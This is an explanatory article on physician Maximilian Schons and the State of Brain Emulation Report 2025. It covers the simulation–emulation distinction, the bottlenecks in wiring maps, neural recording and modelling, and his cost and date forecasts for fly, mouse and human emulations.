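# Maximilian Schons on whole brain emulation timelines and AI safety

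## Who is Maximilian Schons, and what does he mean by brain emulation?

Maximilian Schons is a Germany-based physician and research consultant who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which surveys progress towards brain emulation. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, and so produces the brain's behaviour for the same reasons the brain does. Science fiction writers call this "uploading". Researchers have rough models of the worm, larval zebrafish and fruit fly brains, but Schons considers none of them accurate enough. When he first heard people discuss emulating a human brain, in 2023, he thought the idea was absurd. He now finds it plausible that people alive today will see it happen.

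Five people wrote the report. Schons wrote two other texts by himself, a guide for newcomers dated October 2025 and an essay that Asimov Press published in 2026. His forecasts for mouse and human brains, and most of his opinions about what emulation is good for, appear only under his own name, so it helps to keep these two texts separate from the report.

### From pandemic research to brains

Schons came to brain emulation from clinical research. On the website of his consultancy, MxSchons, he calls himself "a physician who ended up building research infrastructure". During the COVID-19 pandemic he co-wrote the proposal for Germany's National Pandemic Cohort Network, a $30 million platform for collecting data and biological samples from infected people. Schons, Pilgram and colleagues' *The German National Pandemic Cohort Network (NAPKON)* (2022) describes its design. He then ran clinical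 operations as chief medical officer of Alvea, a biotech start-up that dosed its first patient 174 days after its founding. In 2024 he started MxSchons GmbH, which consults on projects that combine biotechnology and AI. Its work includes the Peregrine Report, a collection of expert proposals for reducing AI risk.

None of those posts was in neuroscience. On the project page, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons recalls that the report began in November 2024, when he and Isaak Freeman, now a doctoral student at MIT, set out to write a good article about brain emulation and found that they lacked the basis for half their claims. The literature was scattered across hundreds of papers, and people had shared much of what they knew about the state of the field only in private. The notes grew to hundreds of pages. A preprint, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain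 Emulation Report 2025*, came out in October 2025, and the final release followed in January 2026.

Niccolò Zanichelli, an Italian computational biologist, is listed first and shares first authorship with Schons. Freeman is third. The last two authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, are the established neuroscientists in the group. Shiu built a model of the fruit fly brain as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and Arkhipov has led work on mouse brain models at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. Schons, Freeman and Zanichelli did the research for the first draft, Schons and Zanichelli developed it further, and Shiu and Arkhipov advised throughout. Schons led the work and coordinated the review. The authors also used large language models to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft some of the initial text, and they say they checked all of the output.

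The Foresight Institute, MxSchons GmbH itself and a funder listed as Fieldcrest Foundation in the preprint and Fieldcrest Ventures on the project page paid for the work. The authors were unusually open with their materials for a survey of this kind. With the 175-page report, they published 24 datasets containing 2,086 data points and a cost calculator, the "Budget Guesstimator", which gives a cost breakdown for a chosen organism and imaging method. Anyone can inspect its formulas and propose changes. The work was partly meant to recruit people to brain emulation, a field in which the authors estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly worldwide.

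### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom had already drawn the report's central distinction, between simulation and emulation, in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford University in May 2007. They called it a first draft, but it remained the field's standard reference for the next seventeen years.

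They also gave the difference a formal shape. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f under an input I, and whose output O follows from its state by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G *simulates* the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the system if F is also the same rule as f once the model's states are paired with the system's. A simulation can produce the right outputs through a well-chosen G even if its internal workings differ from the system's, but an emulation must reproduce those workings too.

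A model of a chaotic system can't strictly pass even the weaker test, because small differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics, and they suggested a softer standard in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this framework and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than it would take to pin down the brain that wrote it. Ask the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, and it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would find the stored memory, or report that there was none. (The example presupposes an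 emulation of one particular person, which is more than Schons expects of the first emulations.)

Schons has been somewhat inconsistent about whether large language models are brain simulations. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* calls them very successful brain simulations, and he told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that they are brain simulators "in a sense". Between the two, he wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are *not* brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The essay is wrong by the report's own definition, since a simulation need not resemble its original on the inside. The inconsistency doesn't affect his forecasts, but it may confuse people who read more than one of these texts.

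### How much detail is enough

The definition depends heavily on the "chosen level of detail". Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. They assumed what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, one can ignore the finer detail without getting the larger behaviour wrong. If no such level exists, they wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, the workshop's participants put the likely level between networks of spiking neurons (level 4) and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters (level 6). Two participants thought the first emulations might have to go deeper, to the states and positions of protein complexes.

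Nobody has settled the question since, so Zanichelli and colleagues fix a floor instead. They grade models on seven dimensions and define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must have before they will call it an emulation rather than a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the final release, state that floor briefly. Schons's guide covers the same dimensions but sets a much higher bar, which he calls "biologically faithful" emulation:

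| Dimension | Minimal brain emulation (final release) | Faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to single synapses | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Coverage | Approximately all neurons | Whole brain, in a virtual body |
| Cell types | Some diversity | Diverse neural and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Detailed multi-compartment neurons |
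| Timing | Timescale of neuronal spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | None stated | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None stated | Interacting systems with feedback |

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Synapses are the junctions between neurons. A point neuron is a model cell with no shape that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell and its branches into sections, each with its own voltage, so that the model can capture computation within the branches. Plasticity is the process by which activity changes connections, and learning depends on it. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling, for instance by dopamine, that changes how neurons respond.

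The last two rows matter most. A model could meet the report's minimum with its connections frozen, unable to learn anything, and still be far from what Schons has in mind. The texts also use "faithful" differently. The five authors use it to describe how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference, which the minimum doesn't measure. Schons instead lists required ingredients, and a model could have all of them and still predict badly because its parameters were wrong. Below, "faithful emulation" means one that meets Schons's list, which he describes as a working definition and a lower bar.

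Even "whole brain" needed a number. In the preprint a model qualifies with at least 90% of the brain's neurons; in the final release the threshold is 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Shiu's fly model of 2024 shows that five points can matter. By the count in Schons's guide it had just over 127,000 neurons, about 91% of a fly's 140,000, which would pass the first threshold and fail the second. (In his essay Schons credits the same model with all 140,000.)

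### Three capabilities and five organisms

To build an emulation, researchers must be able to record brain activity, map the brain's wiring and build a model from both. They record the activity of neurons in a living brain with electrodes, or with microscopes and fluorescent markers. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The wiring map determines which model neurons connect, and the recordings help to set how each one behaves. Researchers hold back some of the recordings to test whether the finished model predicts the activity in them.

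Sandberg and Bostrom also named three capabilities in 2008, but they chose scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model. They did not include recording from living brains, since they expected to read the necessary parameters off the scanned tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording a separate requirement because connectivity alone does not reveal firing rates or how strongly a synapse acts. It is still unknown whether a good enough scan could make up for missing recordings, and the answer is decisive for emulating large brains.

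The authors follow the three capabilities through five organisms:

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (roundworm), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva of 5–7 days | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Schons groups the first three organisms in the table together as those with fewer than a million neurons, and he expects the first faithful emulations to come from this group.

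### What the report leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues describe their report as primarily technical. It does not examine the ethical and social side of brain emulation, and it sets aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop had also avoided these subjects, on the view that a better understanding of the brain ought to come first. The report's chapter on embodiment does, however, review the dispute about whether a person's identity depends on the original body, with its hormones and trained muscles, or survives in the brain alone. It also offers only what its authors call a glimpse of neuromodulation and plasticity, and does not discuss in detail which genes and proteins are active in which cells.

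Schons draws the same boundary in his essay, leaving out the philosophy, ethics and risks of emulation. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals or people. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, these would be "species generic" emulations, which have the full range of behaviour and learning typical of their species. That is a step below an emulation that keeps most of a particular individual's memories and skills.

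### Reception

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, called the report "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on that roadmap, and MxSchons quotes him at the top of the project page. Few people are better placed to judge, but Sandberg is also among the 41 experts credited as contributors. In a May 2026 article on the report, the Allen Institute wrote that emulating a human brain is now a matter of "when, not if". A member of the institute's communications staff wrote the article, which quotes no scientists other than Schons and Arkhipov, who works at the institute. Zanichelli presented the work at an event of the Foresight Institute, one of the funders, in a talk recorded as *The State of Brain Emulation in 2025*.

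The authors declare two competing interests. Schons owns the company that coordinated the project and administered the authors' funds. Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that Eon showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body in March 2026. Shiu's stake matters mainly for claims about the fly, because Eon's showpiece is a fly model and the company stands to gain if investors believe that fly emulation is close.

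Assessments by outsiders are harder to find. The most substantial is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong whose writer appears to have had no part in the project. The writer relied primarily on the report and calls it "by far the best source" for detail and for references to the primary literature, but doubts that emulation will arrive in time to matter for AI. The writer's main criticism is that the report's quantitative analysis, like most in the field, treats the brain's connections as fixed, so the modelled brain might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. This criticism is fair, and Zanichelli and colleagues largely concede it in their hardware chapter, where both scenarios for which they estimate computing needs omit long-term plasticity and the resulting emulations could not form new memories. Their estimates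 are therefore for an emulation well short of what Schons calls faithful.

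## What does he think stands in the way of emulating a brain?

Schons thinks a shortage of biological data holds emulation back much more than a shortage of computing power. His main evidence is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm. Computing power can't be the reason, because a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only about 300 neurons.

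Modellers lack the information to set their parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neuron's equations, such as how quickly it recovers after firing or how strongly a synapse acts on it. Schons notes in his guide that one detailed model neuron can easily have 50,000 parameters, which would make about 7 billion for a fly. Researchers adjust them until the model's output resembles measurements from real neurons, a process called model fitting. Often there are too few measurements, and several incompatible sets of parameters fit them equally well.

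Zanichelli and colleagues describe a worm study that gives some feel for the shortage. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the animals' brain activity. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Judging by how fast the errors shrank as the data grew, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. (These were generic machine-learning models with no explicit biophysics, so a model with more biology built in might need fewer.)

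Part of the shortage is organisational. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began building a digital worm around 2011, relied on other scientists' data and had no say in what they measured next. Schons thinks recording, scanning and modelling should happen under one roof, in what he calls a "brain fab".

### Wiring

He is most optimistic about mapping the wiring, because the same basic steps work in most species and the remaining problems are mainly cost and labour. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Tracing them requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres a side. Electron microscopes can achieve this resolution, and the newest ones scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these, running day and night, would take about four years to image a mouse brain and would produce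 about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images.

The tracing software makes "split" errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and "merge" errors, which join two neurons into one. Both are rare in any single image, but an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections of 20 nanometres. Schons uses an error rate of one in 100,000 sections as an example. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%, and it falls to about 8% for an axon five millimetres long.

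Proofreading therefore takes far more labour than any other step. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 of some 100,000 neurons by January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

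The cost of mapping a neuron has nonetheless fallen far. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Schons's guide puts the cost at about $214 for the fly and about $100 for the larval zebrafish, while his essay gives about $100 for small organisms in general. The zebrafish figure must be partly an estimate, since nobody had finished proofreading a whole zebrafish brain when he wrote. Rodent neurons still cost about $1,000 each for proofreading alone. He calculates that the full cost would have to drop to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human to map a whole brain for a billion dollars.

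He places his hopes in three techniques. The first is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in May 2025. It generates many ways of joining neuron fragments, and a second network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, scores whether each result looks like a real neuron. With PATHFINDER, an hour of proofreading covers 67,200 cubic microns of tissue, 84 times the previous figure of about 800. Schons calculates that a gain of 50 to 100 times would bring the cost of proofreading down to that of imaging and storage.

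Even at the new speed, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or some 3,700 person-years, compared with 33 for the fly. (Schons ties the old speed to an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of around 100,000 person-years for a mouse, but that speed, 800 cubic microns an hour, works out at more than 300,000.) Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious than Schons about the result. They call it a step change only "if validated and generalized" to other datasets and kinds of microscope, because the 84-fold gain comes from one high-quality set of images.

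Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling everything in it apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but after a 16-fold expansion it can resolve features that were originally about 20 nanometres apart. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which is useful because modellers need to know which receptors or transmitters a synapse uses, and the grey images from electron microscopes reveal little about this.

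In 2025 a team led by Tavakoli used the method, under the name LICONN, to reconstruct about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its accuracy was comparable to that of electron microscopy. The imaging took 6.5 hours on a standard microscope, and at that rate one machine would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. Faster optics could shorten this considerably. But expansion alone doesn't remove the need for proofreading, and the LICONN team still had to correct its tracings by hand.

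E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make the tracing itself easier. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into brain cells, so that each neuron makes its own random combination. Technicians stain the expanded tissue for a few proteins at a time and read each neuron's combination as a barcode. If the software loses an axon in a damaged section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with single-colour labelling, and the barcodes matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of microns.

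Schons writes that with barcodes "no tracing or proofreading is required". That claim goes well beyond what E11 had demonstrated in its test, which covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues state that whole-brain mapping with barcodes is not currently possible. One reason is that a promising virus for delivering the barcodes reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream. Another is that the barcode proteins spread unevenly inside a neuron, so the far end of an axon may carry a slightly different barcode from the cell body. As of late 2025, none of the three techniques had yielded the complete wiring of any mammal's brain.

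### Recording

Schons worries more about neural recording. Electrodes detect every spike (the brief electrical pulse most neurons use to signal), but a probe samples at most a few thousand cells and damages tissue when inserted. Researchers can record many more cells with fluorescent markers, which are proteins that genetically engineered animals make in their neurons. But the usual markers respond to calcium, which rises when a neuron fires and changes too slowly to reveal every spike.

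Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard nobody has recorded a whole brain in any animal. The best results look like this:

| Organism | Share of neurons | Readings per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 50% | 1.7 | 16 minutes per animal |
| Larval zebrafish | 70–80% | about 1 | about 2 hours |
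| Fruit fly | about 1% | 8–12 | up to 12 hours, only for bright neurons near the surface |
| Mouse | 1–2% | 2 | 80-minute sessions, for a smaller set of 75,000 neurons |
| Human | close to 0% (hundreds of neurons) | enough to catch single spikes | 10–20 minutes in surgery, years with implants |

In the fly and mouse rows, the duration and the share come from different experiments, so no single recording achieved both.

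Imaging works less well in the worm than in the zebrafish because the worm's body twists as it crawls, and tracking software loses the neurons. The fly's brain is full of air-filled breathing tubes that scatter light, and its cell bodies are tiny and tightly packed. In the mouse, scattering hides everything deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Imaging human brains also raises an ethical barrier, since the fluorescent proteins require genetic engineering.

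Schons measures the distance still to go by data rate, the number of neurons multiplied by the readings taken from each per second. He assumes that an ideal recording takes 200 readings per second, enough to follow fast-firing neurons:

- Best recording so far: 1 million neurons × 20 = 20 million readings per second
- Whole mouse brain: 70 million neurons × 200 = 14 billion
- Whole human brain: 86 billion neurons × 200 = 17.2 trillion

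His essay gives these rates as 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², which are each 14 to 20 times too small. Multiplying the number of neurons by the readings per second shows that recording would have to improve 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. Even these figures are probably too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues give the speed of the million-neuron recording as 2 readings per second, not 20. At that speed, the required improvements would be 7,000-fold for a mouse and 8.6 million-fold for a human.

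Faster sensors include fluorescent proteins that respond directly to voltage. One team has used them to film 25 to 33% of a larval zebrafish's neurons more than 200 times a second, though in only one fish. In mice, voltage imaging at similar speeds has reached only about 300 spiking neurons.

Data rate also doesn't measure what the animal was doing. Most large recordings come from animals with their heads clamped in place, which can't hunt or fly. And if two neurons always fire together, researchers may not be able to tell which one drives the other, however long they watch. To find out, they have to switch one on and see what happens to the other. One way to do this is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such experiments key to accurate emulation.

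The most ambitious attempt to record neural activity and map the wiring in the same animal uses a larval zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded over 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. In early 2026, Schons expected the wiring map to be finished that year.

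In March 2025 the researchers published the recordings as a benchmark called ZAPBench, the first standard test of this kind for a vertebrate brain. A model is given part of the recording and must predict the activity that follows, including in a ninth condition held back from training. Early models predicted best over short horizons, and first training one of them on data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. This result is relevant to Schons's plan to pool data from many animals, but it comes from a single attempt on a new benchmark.

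### Modelling

Shiu's 2024 fly model bears on the claim that recordings matter most, because it used so few of them. Its wiring came from a real fly, and its neurons were simple point neurons. The team tuned only one number, the overall strength of all synapses, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct when the team tested them against experiments on real flies.

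Those predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming, two of the best-understood circuits in the fly. The model was much less useful elsewhere. Its neurons stayed silent unless stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The team left out gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells, and treated dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. The model had no body and could not learn. So a wiring map can predict more than Schons's emphasis on recordings might suggest, at least for simple reflexes, but it is still unclear how much of the rest of a fly's behaviour it can predict.

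A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI systems. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. No wiring map of a human brain exists, so the team inferred the connections from brain scans of the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres wide, and a related scan gave the probability that two cubes were connected. The scans could not show which individual neurons were connected, so the team had to guess. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

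The model's activity, converted into a simulated scanner signal, correlated at 0.75 with the real signal across the cortex. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the team had tuned the model to match such signals, and each reading averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues classify human-scale runs like this one as feasibility studies.

The simulation was so slow mostly because the chips spent their time waiting for data. Each GPU holds only some of the neurons, and when one fires, its signal may have to reach hundreds of others on different machines, through cables that can carry only a limited amount of data at once. Each chip can also do arithmetic faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, a problem engineers call the "memory wall". Memory capacity is a third constraint. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a single top GPU of 2025 could do the arithmetic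 for a mouse brain of simple neurons in real time, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the GPU has 0.288.

Schons estimates that such a mouse model would need about 20 GPUs and a human one about 20,000. He expects AI and general computing trends to supply this hardware without special effort from neuroscientists. That seems right for simple neurons. But faithful emulation, his actual goal, requires multi-compartment neurons, which he says can multiply the number of parameters a hundredfold or more. Computing may therefore matter more than his essay suggests.

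### From structure to function

Mapping a brain's wiring is progressing faster than recording its activity. Labs can keep dead tissue under a microscope for years and can add more microscopes. They can do neither with a living brain, and no amount of money will make light pass through several centimetres of it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete maps of mammalian brains to become feasible while recordings continue to cover only small parts of them.

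Schons's answer, also given in the report, is structure-to-function prediction. Researchers would train a model on paired datasets until it could infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, then apply it to neurons that nobody has recorded. Schons compares this to Whisper, a speech-recognition program that learned to transcribe from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text.

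His guide sketches how to collect the data in mice. Researchers would record two cubes of brain per animal, each about one cubic millimetre, at 200 readings per second or more for about ten hours. One cube would come from a fixed list of regions, so that the model could compare individuals, and the location of the other would vary from animal to animal. Afterwards they would map both cubes with expansion microscopy and label the important proteins. He can't say whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours of such data, which at 20 per animal would take 5, 50 or 500 mice.

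The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Schons cites Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, so their size in a brain map gives some indication of their strength. But synaptic strength is one property of one part of a neuron, and knowing it is far from enough to predict when the whole cell fires. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) went further by building a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other zebrafish.

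In the worm, however, Randi and colleagues (2023) found that signals often take routes the wiring diagram does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. They measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating neurons one at a time and watching the others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the worm relies unusually heavily on signalling outside synapses, so mammals' signals may be easier to predict from their wiring.

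Schons names several problems with his own approach. Many neurons extend beyond a cubic millimetre of tissue, so his cubes would cut through them and lose the inputs from elsewhere. A scan of dead tissue can't capture how hormones and neuromodulators change from moment to moment. A model that works in one brain region may fail in another, or in another species. He writes that the approach "might fail entirely", but still considers it the most promising path.

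The training data would also require recordings far beyond what anyone can make today, a difficulty Schons doesn't dwell on. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds roughly 100,000 neurons, and the voltage imaging of 300 neurons mentioned above lasted a little over 20 minutes, not ten hours. Brains with fewer than a million neurons are a more realistic place to start. There, researchers could record nearly every neuron, hide some of the recordings from the model, and see how much worse its predictions become. Schons also wants experiments in larger animals and in cultured tissue, but in October 2025 he knew of no project running them.

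## When does he expect fly, mouse and human emulations, and at what cost?

In 2023, the year Schons first heard people talk seriously about emulating a human brain, the Wellcome Trust published an estimate for mapping the wiring of one mouse brain. Imaging would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. Schons recalls that these numbers made emulating a human brain seem absurd to him. He changed his mind while researching the report, mainly because expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER had made a mouse map look far cheaper. He now finds a human emulation plausible within his readers' lifetimes.

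His estimates, from the essay and the guide, are as follows:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Conditions | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | in 3–8 years | about $100 million | Funding, and better data from whole brains | None beyond the range |
| Mouse | 2030s (guide: mid-2030s) | about $1 billion | Success with a small brain first | 10 times the cost; 10 more years (guide: 10–20) |
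| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions | Generous funding for the earlier steps, no major hiccups | 10 times the cost; 20–50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and his error bars extend only towards later dates and higher costs. His range for a human brain therefore runs from the late 2040s to the 2090s. At ten times the estimated cost, a mouse emulation would cost $10 billion and a human emulation hundreds of billions.

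The five-author report is more reserved. In their summary of it, Zanichelli and colleagues say emulations of small brains could arrive "within the decade" for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They list a mouse project at $1 billion or more and a human one at $10 billion or more, but don't forecast when either would succeed.

Schons bases his estimate of three to eight years on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends. For the step from mouse to human, he reasons from falling costs. A thousandfold drop would take about 20 years if costs halve every two years or so, as in Moore's law for computer chips, but could take less than a decade if they fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did. His optimistic dates for mouse and human emulations are roughly 13 years apart, which is between those two figures.

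### The research sequence

Schons wants evidence from three projects before anyone attempts a large brain. One is the small-brain emulation itself. Another is software that reconstructs neurons without human proofreading, which he expects to take three to five years and cost $5–50 million. The last is a set of feasibility studies on predicting function from structure, which would take two to ten years and cost $50–100 million. Together the three projects would cost $155–250 million. He would also spend up to $5 million building the field, for example on a public database of trends in brain emulation.

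All of these budgets assume centralised organisations. The most centralised version is his proposed "brain fab", which would put the whole process under one roof. Schons points out that the parts already exist in other industries, where chip factories run several electron microscopes on one site and diagnostics firms process more than 100,000 tests a day. Brain projects are tiny next to the Human Genome Project, which involved thousands of scientists. OpenWorm, for example, lists about 125 contributors after a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a prototype fab would cost at least $100 million and a full one at least $1 billion. The prototype alone could cost as much as Schons's entire fly project, whose budget has no separate line for a facility.

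### What $100 million would buy

The guide breaks down the budget for an insect emulation:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One wiring map with labelled proteins | $1 million |
| 50 whole-brain recordings over three years | $25 million |
| Wiring maps to pair with the recordings | $50 million |
| Virtual body, plus some experiments on neuromodulation | $10 million |
| Growth and pruning of connections | no guess |
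| Interacting neuromodulators | no guess |
| Computer hardware | negligible |
| Buffer of about 20% | $15 million |
| **Total** | **about $100 million** |

The two lines without a price are a serious gap, because Schons lists both as requirements for a faithful emulation. He expects the recordings and protein labels to cover part of the work, but writes that further experiments "of unknown scope" are probably necessary. So $100 million is a minimum for a faithful emulation, and the full cost is unknown.

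The items he priced also depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. At the current price of about $100 per neuron, mapping a fly's 140,000 neurons costs $14 million, so 50 flies would cost $700 million. Schons's figure of $1 million per map makes sense only if software takes over nearly all the proofreading. If it does, he thinks further maps of small brains could cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. The recordings are a harder problem, since the best ones capture about 1% of a fly's neurons.

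Larval zebrafish are easier to record, and in his essay Schons calls them the most likely first success. Only one project is pairing a near-complete recording with a wiring map of the same fish, and it has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons budgets $1.5 million per animal. He reasonably expects later datasets to cost much less than the first, but they would have to cost about a seventh as much to fit his budget. They would also have to be better, because the existing recording is far too slow to catch individual spikes.

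### The price of a mouse map

Schons gives several prices for a mouse connectome, all far below the Wellcome Trust's:

| Estimate | First map | Each further map |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | not given |
| Essay, introduction | about $100 million | not given |
| Essay, later on | low hundreds of millions | tens of millions |
| Guide | $200–300 million | $50–75 million |

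Most of the spread comes from equipment. The guide puts the up-front cost of microscopes and other infrastructure at $150–250 million, so the essay's $100 million is too low for a first map unless somebody already has the equipment. Schons also writes that the average could fall below $50 million per mouse, but even at his lowest figures, $150 million up front and $30 million per map, that would require mapping at least eight mice.

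His prices also depend on better proofreading software than PATHFINDER. With PATHFINDER, a mouse brain would still need 7.4 million hours of human work. At the $50 an hour he uses elsewhere in the guide, that would cost $370 million, more than his price for the whole map. The Wellcome Trust's estimate does look out of date, but his $200–300 million is a forecast of what a mouse map will cost as the technology improves, and no one could buy one for that today.

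### What the mouse and human dates depend on

A mouse emulation in the 2030s is possible only if structure-to-function prediction works. Schons thinks it may take 20 to 50 years before anyone can record a whole mouse brain, and elsewhere in the guide he says it may not happen until late this century, if at all. For a human brain, he writes of centuries. If prediction fails, the date for a mouse emulation moves to somewhere between 2045 and the end of the century, and a human emulation has no date. His error bars allow for delays to the plan but not for the failure of prediction, its central idea, though he admits it could fail.

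The schedule is tight even if the idea works. The feasibility studies could take ten years, so they might end after the mid-2030s, when he hopes to have a finished mouse emulation. The US National Institutes of Health plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. That leaves only a few years to make the map, train the predictive model and build the emulation from both.

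Training data could also push the mouse emulation past the $1 billion Schons estimates for the whole project. The MICrONS consortium spent about $100 million recording and scanning one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Schons hopes to cut this to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cubic millimetre. He estimates that a prototype might need recordings and maps of up to 1,000 cubic millimetres, which would cost $0.5–5 billion at the reduced price.

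The human figures conflict more plainly. In his essay, Schons multiplies the price of a mouse map by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome. A few paragraphs later, he prices the first human emulation, which would include that map, at tens of billions. The two figures are compatible only if costs fall several-fold by the 2040s. The connectome figure does use current costs for microscopes and storage, according to a footnote.

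Such a fall is conceivable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion using expansion microscopy with faster optics. Nobody has yet combined those optics with tissue preparation good enough for tracing neurons.

### Sandberg's forecast

Other writers on human emulation sometimes cite a median date of 2064, which comes from Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In each of 100,000 simulated runs, Sandberg drew random dates for three developments: affordable hardware, a method for scanning a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Emulation arrived when the last of the three did. Among the runs in which emulation arrived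 at all, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040.

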